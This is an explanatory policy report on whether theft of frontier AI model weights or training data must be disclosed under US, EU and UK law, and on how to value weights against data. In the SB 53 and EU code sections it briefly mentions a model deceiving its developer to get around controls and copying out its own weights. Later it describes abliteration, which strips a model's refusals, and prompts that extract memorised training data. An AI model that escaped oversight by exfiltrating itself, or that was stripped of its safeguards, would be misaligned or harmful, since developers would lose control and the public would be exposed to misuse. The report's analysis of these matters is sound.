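Every American state requires companies to tell customers when their Social Security numbers are stolen, but a company can usually keep the theft of a frontier model's weights secret as long as no one has been hurt. The clearest exception is a European code of practice, which requires developers that have signed it to report stolen weights to the European Commission within five days. The Commission keeps the reports confidential.

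The laws written specifically for frontier AI are new. As of December 2026, California's has been in force for almost a year and the European Union's for sixteen months. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Why Mercor's notice left out its clients

State breach-notification laws cover personal information, which in Massachusetts means a resident's name together with a Social Security number, a driver's licence or state identity number, or a financial account number. If an intruder gets this information, the company must notify the residents, the attorney general and the state's consumer-affairs office. Laws of this kind led to Uber's notices about its drivers' licences and to the letter that Mercor sent its experts on 25 June 2026, which Massachusetts has put online.

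Mercor told each recipient which of their details the intruder had downloaded, and offered 24 months of free credit monitoring to anyone who enrolled by 1 October. Most of the notice's remaining pages explain how to freeze a credit report and which state officials to contact.

Mercor's letter closely follows the Massachusetts statute, which requires companies to mention the right to a police report and the free credit freeze. If Social Security numbers are involved, companies must also offer at least 18 months of credit monitoring. The statute bars the letter from giving the number of residents affected, so its absence doesn't suggest that Mercor was hiding it.

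The letter does not mention the clients' training data, and the statute did not require it to. The statute is meant to help people protect themselves against identity theft, and a set of medical questions with model answers contains no account numbers. If the intruder took such a dataset, Mercor's contract with the client would determine what Mercor had to tell the client. The client could sue under trade-secret law but would not have to announce the theft.

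These letters are also weak technical evidence. Mercor's letter calls LiteLLM a code-scanning tool, apparently confusing it with the scanner Trivy. The letter is dated 87 days after the intruder's last day in the system, although Mercor had already emailed its experts about the incident in early April. Massachusetts requires notice "as soon as practicable", while some other states, including New York, set a thirty-day limit.

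### What listed companies must tell investors

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted a rule in 2023 that could cover the theft of weights as well as data. A listed company must publicly report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must decide this without unreasonable delay. It can leave out technical details that would hinder its response, and the US attorney general can postpone the report if disclosure would endanger national security or public safety.

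This is the only rule discussed here that would quickly make a theft of weights public, but the company itself judges whether the theft is material. RAND cited a training cost of nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, about 0.06 percent of the roughly $350 billion in revenue that Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported for 2024. Alphabet could call such a loss immaterial if it considered only the cost, but that would be harder if the theft let a competitor catch up, because lost competitiveness also counts. The rule generally doesn't cover developers with no publicly traded shares.

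### California's condition of death or injury

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. Unauthorised access to, or modification or exfiltration (removal from the developer's systems) of, a frontier model's weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". That condition appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, and in an analysis for the California State Assembly.

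Companies therefore do not have to report the theft of a model that nobody has yet used to hurt anyone. They must report critical safety incidents within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But on a literal reading, a theft counts as a critical safety incident only after it has hurt somebody, so the 24-hour deadline cannot apply before then.

The definition has three other parts. One covers harm from a catastrophic risk, such as more than a billion dollars of damage from a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision. A developer would probably not have to report a thief who used a stolen model to take $900 million from banks, if he directed the model himself and injured no one. Another part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If no one was injured,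 a developer could therefore have to report a model that tricked it and copied out its own weights, but not a human who stole the same weights. The last part covers loss of control of a model, again only if it causes death or injury.

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The largest LLaMA model, which leaked in 2023, took about 5.5 × 10²³, or less than one percent of that threshold, by the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter per training token. The law does not make developers report stolen training data, source code or algorithmic insights as such, so it would not have covered the 2023 break-in at OpenAI either.

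SB 53's whistleblower provisions use a broader definition, which also includes weight thefts that cause property damage or loss. This definition only helps determine which employees the law protects. It does not require anyone to report a theft, and the provisions protect an employee who tells the attorney general about one only if the employee reasonably believes that the information reveals a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law.

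A developer with annual revenue above $500 million faces a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report an incident. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty but face no penalty under this law. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

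### How New York narrowed its rule

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began with a much broader duty. An early State Senate version of the bill covered "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of a frontier model's weights. The incident had to give demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, such as a hundred deaths or serious injuries, but nobody had to be hurt. A theft of weights that could help someone make a biological weapon might well have qualified. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

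Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and those changes became law the following March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the definition with California's, including the condition of death or bodily injury. It also set the maximum penalties at $1 million and $3 million. Older summaries can therefore mislead. For example, one in the National Law Review lists theft of weights as reportable without mentioning that condition.

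New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it may have to report before finishing its investigation.

The reports go to DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the state has already opened its online portal, and on 17 November the attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI law. DIGIT may consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. It could try to use this power to require reports of all weight thefts, but a developer could object that lawmakers had deliberately removed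 that duty.

Both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. Instead, officials will publish yearly summaries or send them to lawmakers, without company names. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's is due a year later, under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). California doesn't require companies to report thefts of weights that hurt nobody, so a summary that lists no thefts won't be evidence that none occurred.

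An Illinois law with similar requirements also takes effect in 2027. It adds independent audits of developers' compliance, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

### The European code and stolen weights

The EU's AI Act applies to smaller models than the American state laws do. It has special rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and presumes that risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 55, providers of these models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" and adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

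A theft of weights that harms nobody may not be a serious incident under the Act. The Act defines serious incidents by their results, such as death, serious harm to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer could argue that its property is unharmed because it still has the original weights. *Recital 115*, which explains the reporting duty, also refers to incidents caused by a model's "development or use", and copying a file is arguably neither. The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents does not settle the question because, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, it covers only high-risk AI systems.

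The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is more specific. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, and those that do must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of their model's involvement. This includes "(self-)exfiltration" of weights, whether a thief takes them or the model copies itself, even if nobody is injured. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists other deadlines that depend on the harm, with two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and fifteen for serious harm to health or property.

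But the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. A developer that has not signed must still obey the Act, but can dispute whether the Act covers a theft that causes no visible harm. Either way, the public does not see the reports.

### Data protection and critical infrastructure

European and British data-protection laws cover much more training data than American breach laws, because they define personal data as any information about an identifiable person. A company must report a breach to the data-protection regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people concerned. A stolen collection of public web pages might not meet this test, but stolen conversations between users and a chatbot probably would.

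Weights might also count, because models can memorise parts of their training data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. After a theft, a developer would therefore have to consider whether someone could extract a person's details from the weights.

Britain has no law that specifically requires developers to report stolen frontier models. Its 2018 network-security rules require cloud services and some other providers to report incidents that substantially disrupt their service, but a thief can copy weights without disrupting the service.

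In the United States, the broadest duty to report may come from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). Congress passed it in 2022, but companies do not have to report until a final rule from the cybersecurity agency CISA takes effect. CISA's 2024 proposal would give larger companies in critical sectors, including information technology, 72 hours to report a substantial loss of confidentiality in their systems. The theft of a frontier model's weights would very likely qualify, even if nobody was hurt. The reports would be confidential, and the act limits their use in lawsuits.

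### The rules side by side

| Rule and status | Who must report | Weights stolen, nobody hurt | Training data stolen | Deadline and recipient | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state breach laws, in force | Companies holding residents' personal information | No | Only if it contains certain personal details | Varies; the people affected and usually a state official | Often; some states post the notices |
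| SEC rule, adopted 2023 | Listed companies | If material | If material | Four business days after deciding it is material; SEC | Yes |
| California's SB 53, in force | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations | No | No | 15 days; Office of Emergency Services | Only in anonymous summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations | No | No | 72 hours; DIGIT | Only in anonymous summaries |
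| EU AI Act, Article 55, in force | Providers of models with systemic risk | Doubtful | Only if it leads to serious harm | Without undue delay; AI Office | No |
| EU code of practice, voluntary | Developers that signed it | Yes | Not explicitly | Five days; AI Office | No |
| EU and UK data protection, in force | Organisations responsible for personal data | Only if the weights reveal personal data | If it puts people at risk | 72 hours; data-protection regulator | Usually not |
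| CIRCIA, once a final rule takes effect | Larger companies in critical sectors | Very likely, as proposed | If the loss is substantial, as proposed | 72 hours; CISA | No |

### A theft that hurts nobody

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, has no publicly traded shares, earns $800 million a year, and sells a frontier model in America and Europe. In March 2027 its security team discovers that an intruder copied the model's weights in January. The intruder took nothing else, and nobody has been hurt.

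Larkfield does not have to report the theft under the state breach laws, the SEC rule or the frontier-AI laws in California and New York. Larkfield's executives can probably keep the theft from every American authority unless CIRCIA's final rule is in effect by then. If Larkfield has signed the European code, it has five days to tell the AI Office. If it hasn't, its lawyers can argue that no serious incident has occurred, though they would still have to check the weights for personal data.

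The intruder might also have copied the human ratings used to train the model, along with the raters' names and bank-account numbers. Larkfield would then have to notify the raters, perhaps with a letter like Mercor's. The letter could describe the stolen account numbers without mentioning the far more valuable weights.

California requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for securing unreleased weights and to follow it, and forbids materially false statements about whether they do. If a journalist asks about a break-in and Larkfield falsely replies that it followed its plan, it risks a penalty of up to $1 million, or about eleven hours' revenue. It could decline to comment without risking a penalty under the rule against false statements.

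If someone used the stolen model to injure a person, Larkfield would have to report to both states, but only after discovering the injury and its connection to the theft. The thief may have removed anything that identified the model, so Larkfield might never find out.

### What a wider duty would achieve

A duty to report every theft of frontier weights would help others prepare. If the intruder got in through a flaw in common cloud software, other developers could fix it before the intruder reached them. If the stolen model was good at finding security flaws, banks and hospitals could patch their own systems sooner. The police could also look for the thief while the logs still existed, which the FBI had no chance to do after the 2023 break-in at OpenAI.

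A legal duty to report could also make the absence of reported thefts more informative to researchers. In the earlier illustration, developers detected 30 percent of thefts and disclosed 20 percent of those, so a theft had a 6 percent chance of becoming known. If a legal duty raised the disclosure rate to 90 percent and officials published yearly totals, that chance would rise to 27 percent. The chance that ten independent thefts would all go uncounted would fall from 54 percent to about 4 percent.

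Companies may not comply with a duty to report, but Amir and colleagues found a lower rate of hidden attacks among companies incorporated in states with such a duty, which suggests that it helps.

### How a duty could backfire

Public reports can help other attackers and alert the thief, and victims who delay an announcement are sometimes right to fear this. California's lawmakers gave similar reasons for keeping incident reports secret. Extortionists can also exploit a duty to disclose. In November 2023 the ransomware gang ALPHV complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to report the attack.

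Most of these objections concern what becomes public and when, so they are much weaker against confidential reports. A government office that collects such reports must still protect them well, because a spy who obtained them would learn which developers had been robbed and how.

A harder problem is that a duty to report can discourage companies from looking for thefts. Larkfield has to report only what it discovers. If every discovery leads to an official inquiry and perhaps lawsuits, an executive may decide not to pay for better monitoring. New York's rule on reasonable belief helps only a little, because it applies to facts the developer has already learned.

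With the same invented figures, detection would have to fall from 30 to below 7 percent before a reporting duty with 90 percent compliance made fewer thefts known than today. That is a large fall, and developers have their own reasons to catch intruders. But a smaller fall could still do harm, because developers cannot stop an intruder they have not noticed from coming back.

Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring developers to keep and review access logs, and by having outsiders check that they do. They could also limit the use of reports in lawsuits, as CIRCIA does. The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, reporting an incident does not protect a developer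 from lawsuits over the incident.

### Confidential reports and sharing between companies

Requiring companies to report every theft of frontier weights confidentially, with totals published, would provide most of the benefits with less danger. California and New York already have offices to receive such reports, so the main change would be to require reports of stolen weights even when no one is killed or injured. Officials in both states can pass reports to other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators to share the reports securely between states.

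When reports are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether the company described the theft accurately or whether officials did anything about it. Publishing small totals may also reveal too much. If only five companies in a state train frontier models, a count of one theft could prompt people to search for the victim. Officials could publish the total after a delay or combine the figures from several states.

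Neither state's law sets up a way to warn other developers, who may need the information most. Companies can warn each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded group whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its director, Meserole, told a congressional subcommittee that all six had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities (*The AI Security Landscape*, 2026).

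Meserole asked for clear guidance on what competitors may tell each other under antitrust and export-control law. Companies also need to know when the government might have to publish information they give it voluntarily. He argued for strengthening existing channels, which companies already trust, instead of building new ones. He also argued for limiting reports to information others can act on.

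The Forum can probably warn its members faster than a state office could, and a victim can speak more freely there than in public. But telling the Forum about a stolen model means admitting the theft to direct competitors, and companies are least likely to honor a voluntary agreement when the news would embarrass them most. The Forum also doesn't include suppliers such as Mercor and Fireworks, through which intruders have reached other companies' data.

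## What weights are worth compared with training data

The value of a stolen file affects how the law treats the theft. A listed company has to tell investors about a theft only if the theft is material, and a judge considers the victim's loss when choosing a sentence. But the value of the same file can range from almost nothing to billions of dollars, depending on how it is measured.

To some thieves, weights are worth more than training data at the time of the theft, because a thief can use them at once and most training data is public. This advantage is much smaller a year later, when a free model can probably do what the stolen one does, while private training data may still be useful.

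### Three measures of value

*Replacement cost* is what it would cost to make the weights or training data again. The *owner's loss* is the sales and technical lead the owner loses because of the theft, plus any legal costs. The *thief's gain* is what the thief can earn or save with the copy, minus the cost of using it.

Replacement cost is the easiest of these measures to estimate, but it can be badly misleading. After a theft, the owner still has the weights, so it has nothing to replace. The thief also can't gain much more than it would cost to get an equally good model another way. A model that cost $500 million to train is worth little to a thief who can download a free one that does the same work.

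Meta reported that training the largest version of LLaMA took about a million chip-hours, which would cost roughly two million dollars at two dollars an hour. Meta lost no sales when the model leaked, because it was giving the weights to researchers for free. The hobbyists who downloaded the leaked files got a model that hardly any of them could have trained.

### What a frontier model costs to develop

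In 2024, RAND cited estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. The most expensive training run to date cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts data up to July 2026 from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. That tenfold increase took a little over three years, so the highest training cost roughly doubled each year.

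These estimates cover only the final training run. Epoch AI counts wear on the chips, servers and network equipment during the run, plus electricity. The developer also pays for earlier experiments, which usually cost far more. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the two costs for three companies. The last column of the table multiplies the paper's figures.

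| Company and period | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs | Final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |

Each row covers all the models the company released over about a year. The rest of the money went on experiments, generating artificial training data, and unreleased models. The shares are uncertain because Denain and Wu had to assume how efficiently the chips worked and what each cost per hour ($1.50 to $3.00). A single video model accounts for about 40 percent of MiniMax's final runs. Without it, the company's share would be close to the other two.

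Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to the prospectus it published that October before its planned share sale. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing of all kinds in 2025, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent nearly $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

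Each of these totals covers more than one model. Anthropic released several models in the first half of 2026 and was already working on later ones. If it spent the same share on final runs as the three companies in the table, those runs cost between $0.6 and $1.3 billion in total. The final run for a single frontier model would then have cost a few hundred million dollars, which fits Poleg's chart. With a fair share of the research included, the model would have cost perhaps several billion. Salaries and purchased training data would add to that.

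The gap between those two figures matters for the replacement cost. Someone who already knew exactly what to do could remake the model for the price of the final run, but the original developer also had to pay to find out what works. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns this from the leading companies could match their results for a fraction of the original cost.

### What the owner loses

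Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. A theft could have put at most that much at risk over that period, and any realistic loss would be far smaller, because a large company won't knowingly run its business on a stolen model that a court could order it to stop using at any time. An openly advertised copy would also attract a lawsuit within days.

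The spread of good free models gives a rough idea of how much a developer loses when others can run a similar model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, wrote in August that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming and other tasks that had driven Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. Anthropic's revenue still rose by 45 percent between the second and third quarters, to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considered this slow for Anthropic, but mainly blamed the quality of its models compared with those of OpenAI and others.

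Anthropic kept growing after free models nearly as good as its own became available, though nobody knows how much faster it would have grown without them. A stolen copy of its best model would be a closer substitute, but the thief would have to hide where it came from. The greater danger for the owner is probably that a competitor studies the copy, or trains its own model on the copy's answers, and then sells a product that looks legitimate.

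### How quickly weights lose their value

Stolen weights lose value as the free alternatives improve. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured this with an index that combines the results of many tests into one score. The average gap was eight points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months and seven points.

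Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. By April, someone who had stolen Gemini 3 Pro's weights in November 2025 would have had a model only slightly better than one anybody could download.

Other measurements give similar results, but a single average hides differences between models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses a different index and found that GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. But the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 on that index, while GLM-5.2 scored 51. Someone who stole the best model might therefore have kept an advantage over free models for longer than 3.4 months.

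The lag also depends on the task. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. It was about seven months on a test of whether models can understand photos of furniture assembly. Developers can tune their models to well-known public tests, so the lag in everyday work may be longer than the averages.

A lead of four to seven months is much shorter than the roughly nineteen months Google took to discover Linwei Ding's copying. If a developer took that long to discover that its weights had been stolen, the thief would already have had most of the commercial benefit, and an injunction against using the model would come too late to prevent much of the loss.

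Stolen weights lose value quickly only as long as companies keep publishing strong models. If governments restricted these releases, or if companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai stopped publishing their best models, stolen weights would stay valuable for longer, especially to someone whom the leading developers refuse to serve.

### What the thief still has to pay

The thief also needs machines to run the model on. Developers of closed models rarely say how large their models are, but Kimi K3 gives an idea of the cost. K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes, and the Nvidia chips to which Denain and Wu's prices apply hold 80 gigabytes each, so the model needs at least twenty chips, or three servers with eight each. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, renting those servers costs between $315,000 and $630,000 a year, which a gang could afford.

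Serving a model to many customers is far more expensive. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion doing so in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip and another $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI. Only a large company or a state could offer a stolen model at close to the original's scale, and it might have enough chips and engineers to train a strong model of its own.

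Smaller users of stolen weights would save at most what they would have paid the developer. Anthropic kept about 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after paying for the computing that served its customers. A company that buys $10 million of Claude usage in a year therefore uses about $1.5 million of computing. If it ran stolen weights just as efficiently, it would save about $8.5 million. After a few months, it could save nearly as much legally by switching to an open-weight model.

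### Harm that the price leaves out

All three measures cover only the theft's effects on the owner and the thief. A stolen model that can find flaws in banking software or explain how to make a biological weapon can also harm people unconnected to either.

A developer may notice when a customer misuses a closed model. Anthropic discovered that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", banned the accounts and used what it had learned to improve its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Nobody monitors a thief who runs the weights on private machines, and the thief can remove the model's refusals with a technique called abliteration. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", CBS News reports. Peter Garraghan, whose company Mindgard sells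 protection for AI systems, says every open-weight model has an abliterated version.

This danger also shrinks as free models catch up, because a criminal who can download an equally capable model doesn't need the stolen one. But a lead of a few months can matter a great deal. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and an attacker with a copy could have looked for flaws in the same software while its makers were still repairing it. Defenders also benefit from strong models, as more than seventy companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July 2026 letter supporting open-weight models. That argument applies much less to a stolen model, because the thief can use it while most defenders can't.

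A model may be most dangerous in the wrong hands during the same months when it is most valuable. But a model's price doesn't determine how much harm its theft could do. A small specialised model for designing toxins could be cheap to train and have few paying customers, yet its theft could be more serious than that of an expensive chatbot.

### What it would cost to write the training text

Training data is worth much more than weights when measured by replacement cost. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024.

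The estimate is deliberately low. It assumes that writers type 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. Each word then costs about a fifth of a cent, and a 70,000-word novel costs about $150. The same method values the 40 million words of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, although its publisher spent about $32 million on the fifteenth edition, not counting printing.

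For most of the models, writing the training text would have cost an estimated 10 to 1,000 times as much as training, and for DeepSeek V3 about 6,000 times as much. Counting each of DeepSeek V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens as one word, the text would cost about $32 billion to write, compared with $5.576 million for the final training run. For eight of ten large developers, the text would have cost more than a tenth of a year's revenue, and for three of them more than a full year's revenue.

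The ratios depend heavily on what counts as the cost of training. Kandpal and Raffel included chips, energy and, for some models, salaries, but not the years of experiments. If research costs ten times as much as the final run, as it did at OpenAI in 2024, the ratios fall by a factor of about ten. For DeepSeek, using analysts' estimate of more than $500 million for hardware would lower the ratio from thousands to about sixty or less. The text would still cost more than the training in most cases, but by a much smaller margin.

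The method also treats every word as equally necessary. Kandpal and Raffel cite research that found little loss in quality when developers trained on the same text four times, so a developer that had to pay writers would order far less text. But it would have to pay much more than $3.85 an hour for someone to write a textbook on organic chemistry.

Kandpal and Raffel argue that developers should pay the people who wrote the text, and most of the objections they discuss are to this proposal rather than to the estimate. One is that a model learns from text and produces something new, much as a programmer can earn a promotion with what she learned from a blog post without owing the blogger anything. Another is that only the richest companies could afford to pay, so requiring payment would strengthen them against smaller competitors.

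The text already exists because people wrote it for other reasons, and anyone can copy a public web page for almost nothing. If someone steals a developer's collection of public pages, the developer can still use it, and the thief has gained something that was free anyway. The owner's loss and the thief's gain are therefore both close to zero, even though the replacement cost could be $32 billion.

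### Filtering and mixing

A developer's copy of the public web is still somewhat more useful than the raw pages. Software has removed duplicates, spam and badly written text, and engineers have decided how much code, mathematics and foreign-language text to include. A thief would not have to repeat this work.

But much of that work is also available for free. FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web pages, contains about 15 trillion tokens. Kandpal and Raffel note that researchers have also published collections of out-of-copyright or permissively licensed text, some with trillions of words. The developer's mixing proportions are harder to get, but they fit on a page, so a thief who wanted them would not need to move 60 terabytes of text.

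An old copy of the web may become more valuable with time. More and more websites ask AI developers not to crawl them, although there is evidence that developers often ignore these requests, and other websites have disappeared. Someone who starts collecting now can't get everything that was online five years ago, except from public archives.

### What developers pay for other data

Developers pay for data that they can't freely take from the web or would rather not take without permission. Most of the known prices come from 2024 and 2025.

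| Kind of data | Example | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed posts | Reddit's contracts, signed in January 2024 | $203 million over two to three years |
| Licensed news | News Corp's agreement with OpenAI, May 2024 | Up to $250 million over five years, partly in credits |
| Licensed books | HarperCollins' offer to its authors, November 2024 | $5,000 per book for three years, half for the author |
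| Expert-made exercises and ratings | Mercor's payments to its experts, October 2025 | More than $1.5 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour |

These prices make Kandpal and Raffel's estimate look very low. HarperCollins offered about thirty times the $150 they estimated for a novel, and Mercor's experts earned about 22 times the hourly wage used in the estimate. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors roughly $3,000 per book to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies, but that was compensation for illegal copying, not a market price for training on the books.

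The price of a licence is a poor measure of what a thief would gain from stealing training data. OpenAI can read News Corp's articles with an ordinary subscription, and it pays mainly for permission to use them and for a steady supply of new ones. A thief gets neither, and one willing to use the articles without permission could have copied them from the newspapers' websites.

Expert-made data, by contrast, isn't on any website. Developers commission medical questions with model answers, programming tasks with automatic tests, and simulated offices in which an AI agent can practise. Surge AI, which supplies this kind of data, reportedly had more than $1 billion in revenue in 2024, and its competitor Scale AI about $870 million. In September 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year on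 simulated environments alone.

The suppliers' revenues overstate any one dataset's value, because they include many customers' orders and cover the suppliers' costs and profits. But they do show that developers pay a great deal for such data, even though they already have trillions of tokens of free text. A competitor with a stolen dataset could avoid much of that expense.

Records of how people use a model have no obvious market price, since developers seldom sell them. A new company can't easily buy equivalent records, and it needs millions of users to produce its own. The programming sessions that a thief took from Cursor are records of this kind.

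The most valuable part of a dataset is hard to identify. In principle, a developer can measure an example's value by retraining the model without it and comparing the results. Doing that for every example would take far too much computing, as Kandpal and Raffel explain, and the faster approximations are still too slow or inaccurate for the largest models. A thief with terabytes of unlabelled files would have even more trouble finding the best ones.

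### What weights reveal about their training data

A thief who takes only the weights also gets some of the training data, because models memorise parts of it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed this in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) by asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began printing passages from its training data, including people's contact details. The researchers spent $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 passages.

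Having the weights makes it easier to extract training data from a model. A developer can block suspicious requests to its own service, but not requests to a copy on the thief's machines. The thief can also read the exact probability that the model gives to each next word, and use it to test whether the model has memorised a passage. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues used this method in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce short excerpts at least half the time. It had memorised very little of most other books.

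*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates, based on small models, that a model can store at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 70 billion parameters could hold about 32 gigabytes. A training set of 15 trillion tokens takes up about 60 terabytes, nearly two thousand times as much. Text compresses well, so the model might hold several times more of the training set than that comparison suggests, but probably still less than one percent.

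Most of what a model memorises is text that appears many times in the training data, such as famous books and standard software licences, which a thief can easily get elsewhere. Private training data may leak as well. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero et al., 2025) reported that open-weight models, given almost no prompt, often produced text very similar to their post-training exercises. A thief could collect many of these exercises but wouldn't know how many were accurate or what was missing.

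There is a good argument that weights are worth more to a thief than training data. A thief who has the weights can recover some of the data from them, but one who has only the data still has to train a model. The stolen model can also generate any number of new exercises and solutions, which might be a decent substitute for the originals.

### How long data stays useful

A developer can use the same training data for more than one model. A set of surgical questions checked by surgeons, for example, can help train this year's model and next year's, whatever their design. A competitor that steals the questions can use them in every model it makes, whereas stolen weights provide only one model.

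Private data also loses value over time. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from an exercise only if it sometimes gets it right and sometimes wrong, so a programming exercise that was hard in 2025 may be useless for training a model from 2027. Ratings that compare two weak answers also become less helpful once models stop giving such answers. How quickly this happens is not publicly known, and it surely varies between subjects. Models improve very quickly at mathematics problems with a single correct answer, whereas a doctor's judgement of how to tell a patient bad news may stay useful for many years.

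A stolen dataset is also easier to use in secret than stolen weights. A competitor that trains on it produces its own weights, so comparing them with the owner's would not reveal the theft. If the owner hid a few invented facts in the data before the theft, it could check whether the competitor's model reproduces them.

### Personal data

The damage from stolen personal data has little to do with whether anyone can train a model on it. When intruders took the licence images of thousands of Uber drivers from Fireworks, criminals could use them to open accounts in the drivers' names, even though the images were of no particular use for building a better chatbot. Stolen conversations can contain a confession, a diagnosis or a company's plans.

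The damage from leaked personal data doesn't end when a better model comes out. A company can replace a stolen password in minutes, but drivers can't change their dates of birth, and patients can't make a leaked conversation about an illness private again. The developer pays nothing to replace the data, and the thief may sell each record for very little. Most of the loss falls on people who had no say in how the data was stored.

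Weights can also contain personal data, but usually only in scattered fragments. A thief who wants to blackmail a particular person would find a searchable file of conversations far more useful than a model that may not reproduce any of them.

### A choice between weights and private data

Suppose a competing developer can steal either the weights of a current frontier model or the private data that helped train it, but not both. The developer has enough chips and engineers to train its own models, and it sells online access to customers who don't know where the models come from.

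With the weights, the competitor can sell a better model until a free one catches up. Suppose this wins it one percent of what Anthropic's customers paid in the third quarter of 2026, which is $168 million, or $56 million a month. If it uses computing as efficiently as Anthropic, it keeps about 85 percent after paying for it, or $48 million a month. Over four months, the average lag reported by Epoch AI, the competitor gains about $190 million. If the model is valuable mainly for cybersecurity, the lead lasts about six and a half months and the gain rises to about $310 million. If the competitor has to charge half of Anthropic's prices to win the same amount of use, the gain over four months falls to about $80 million.

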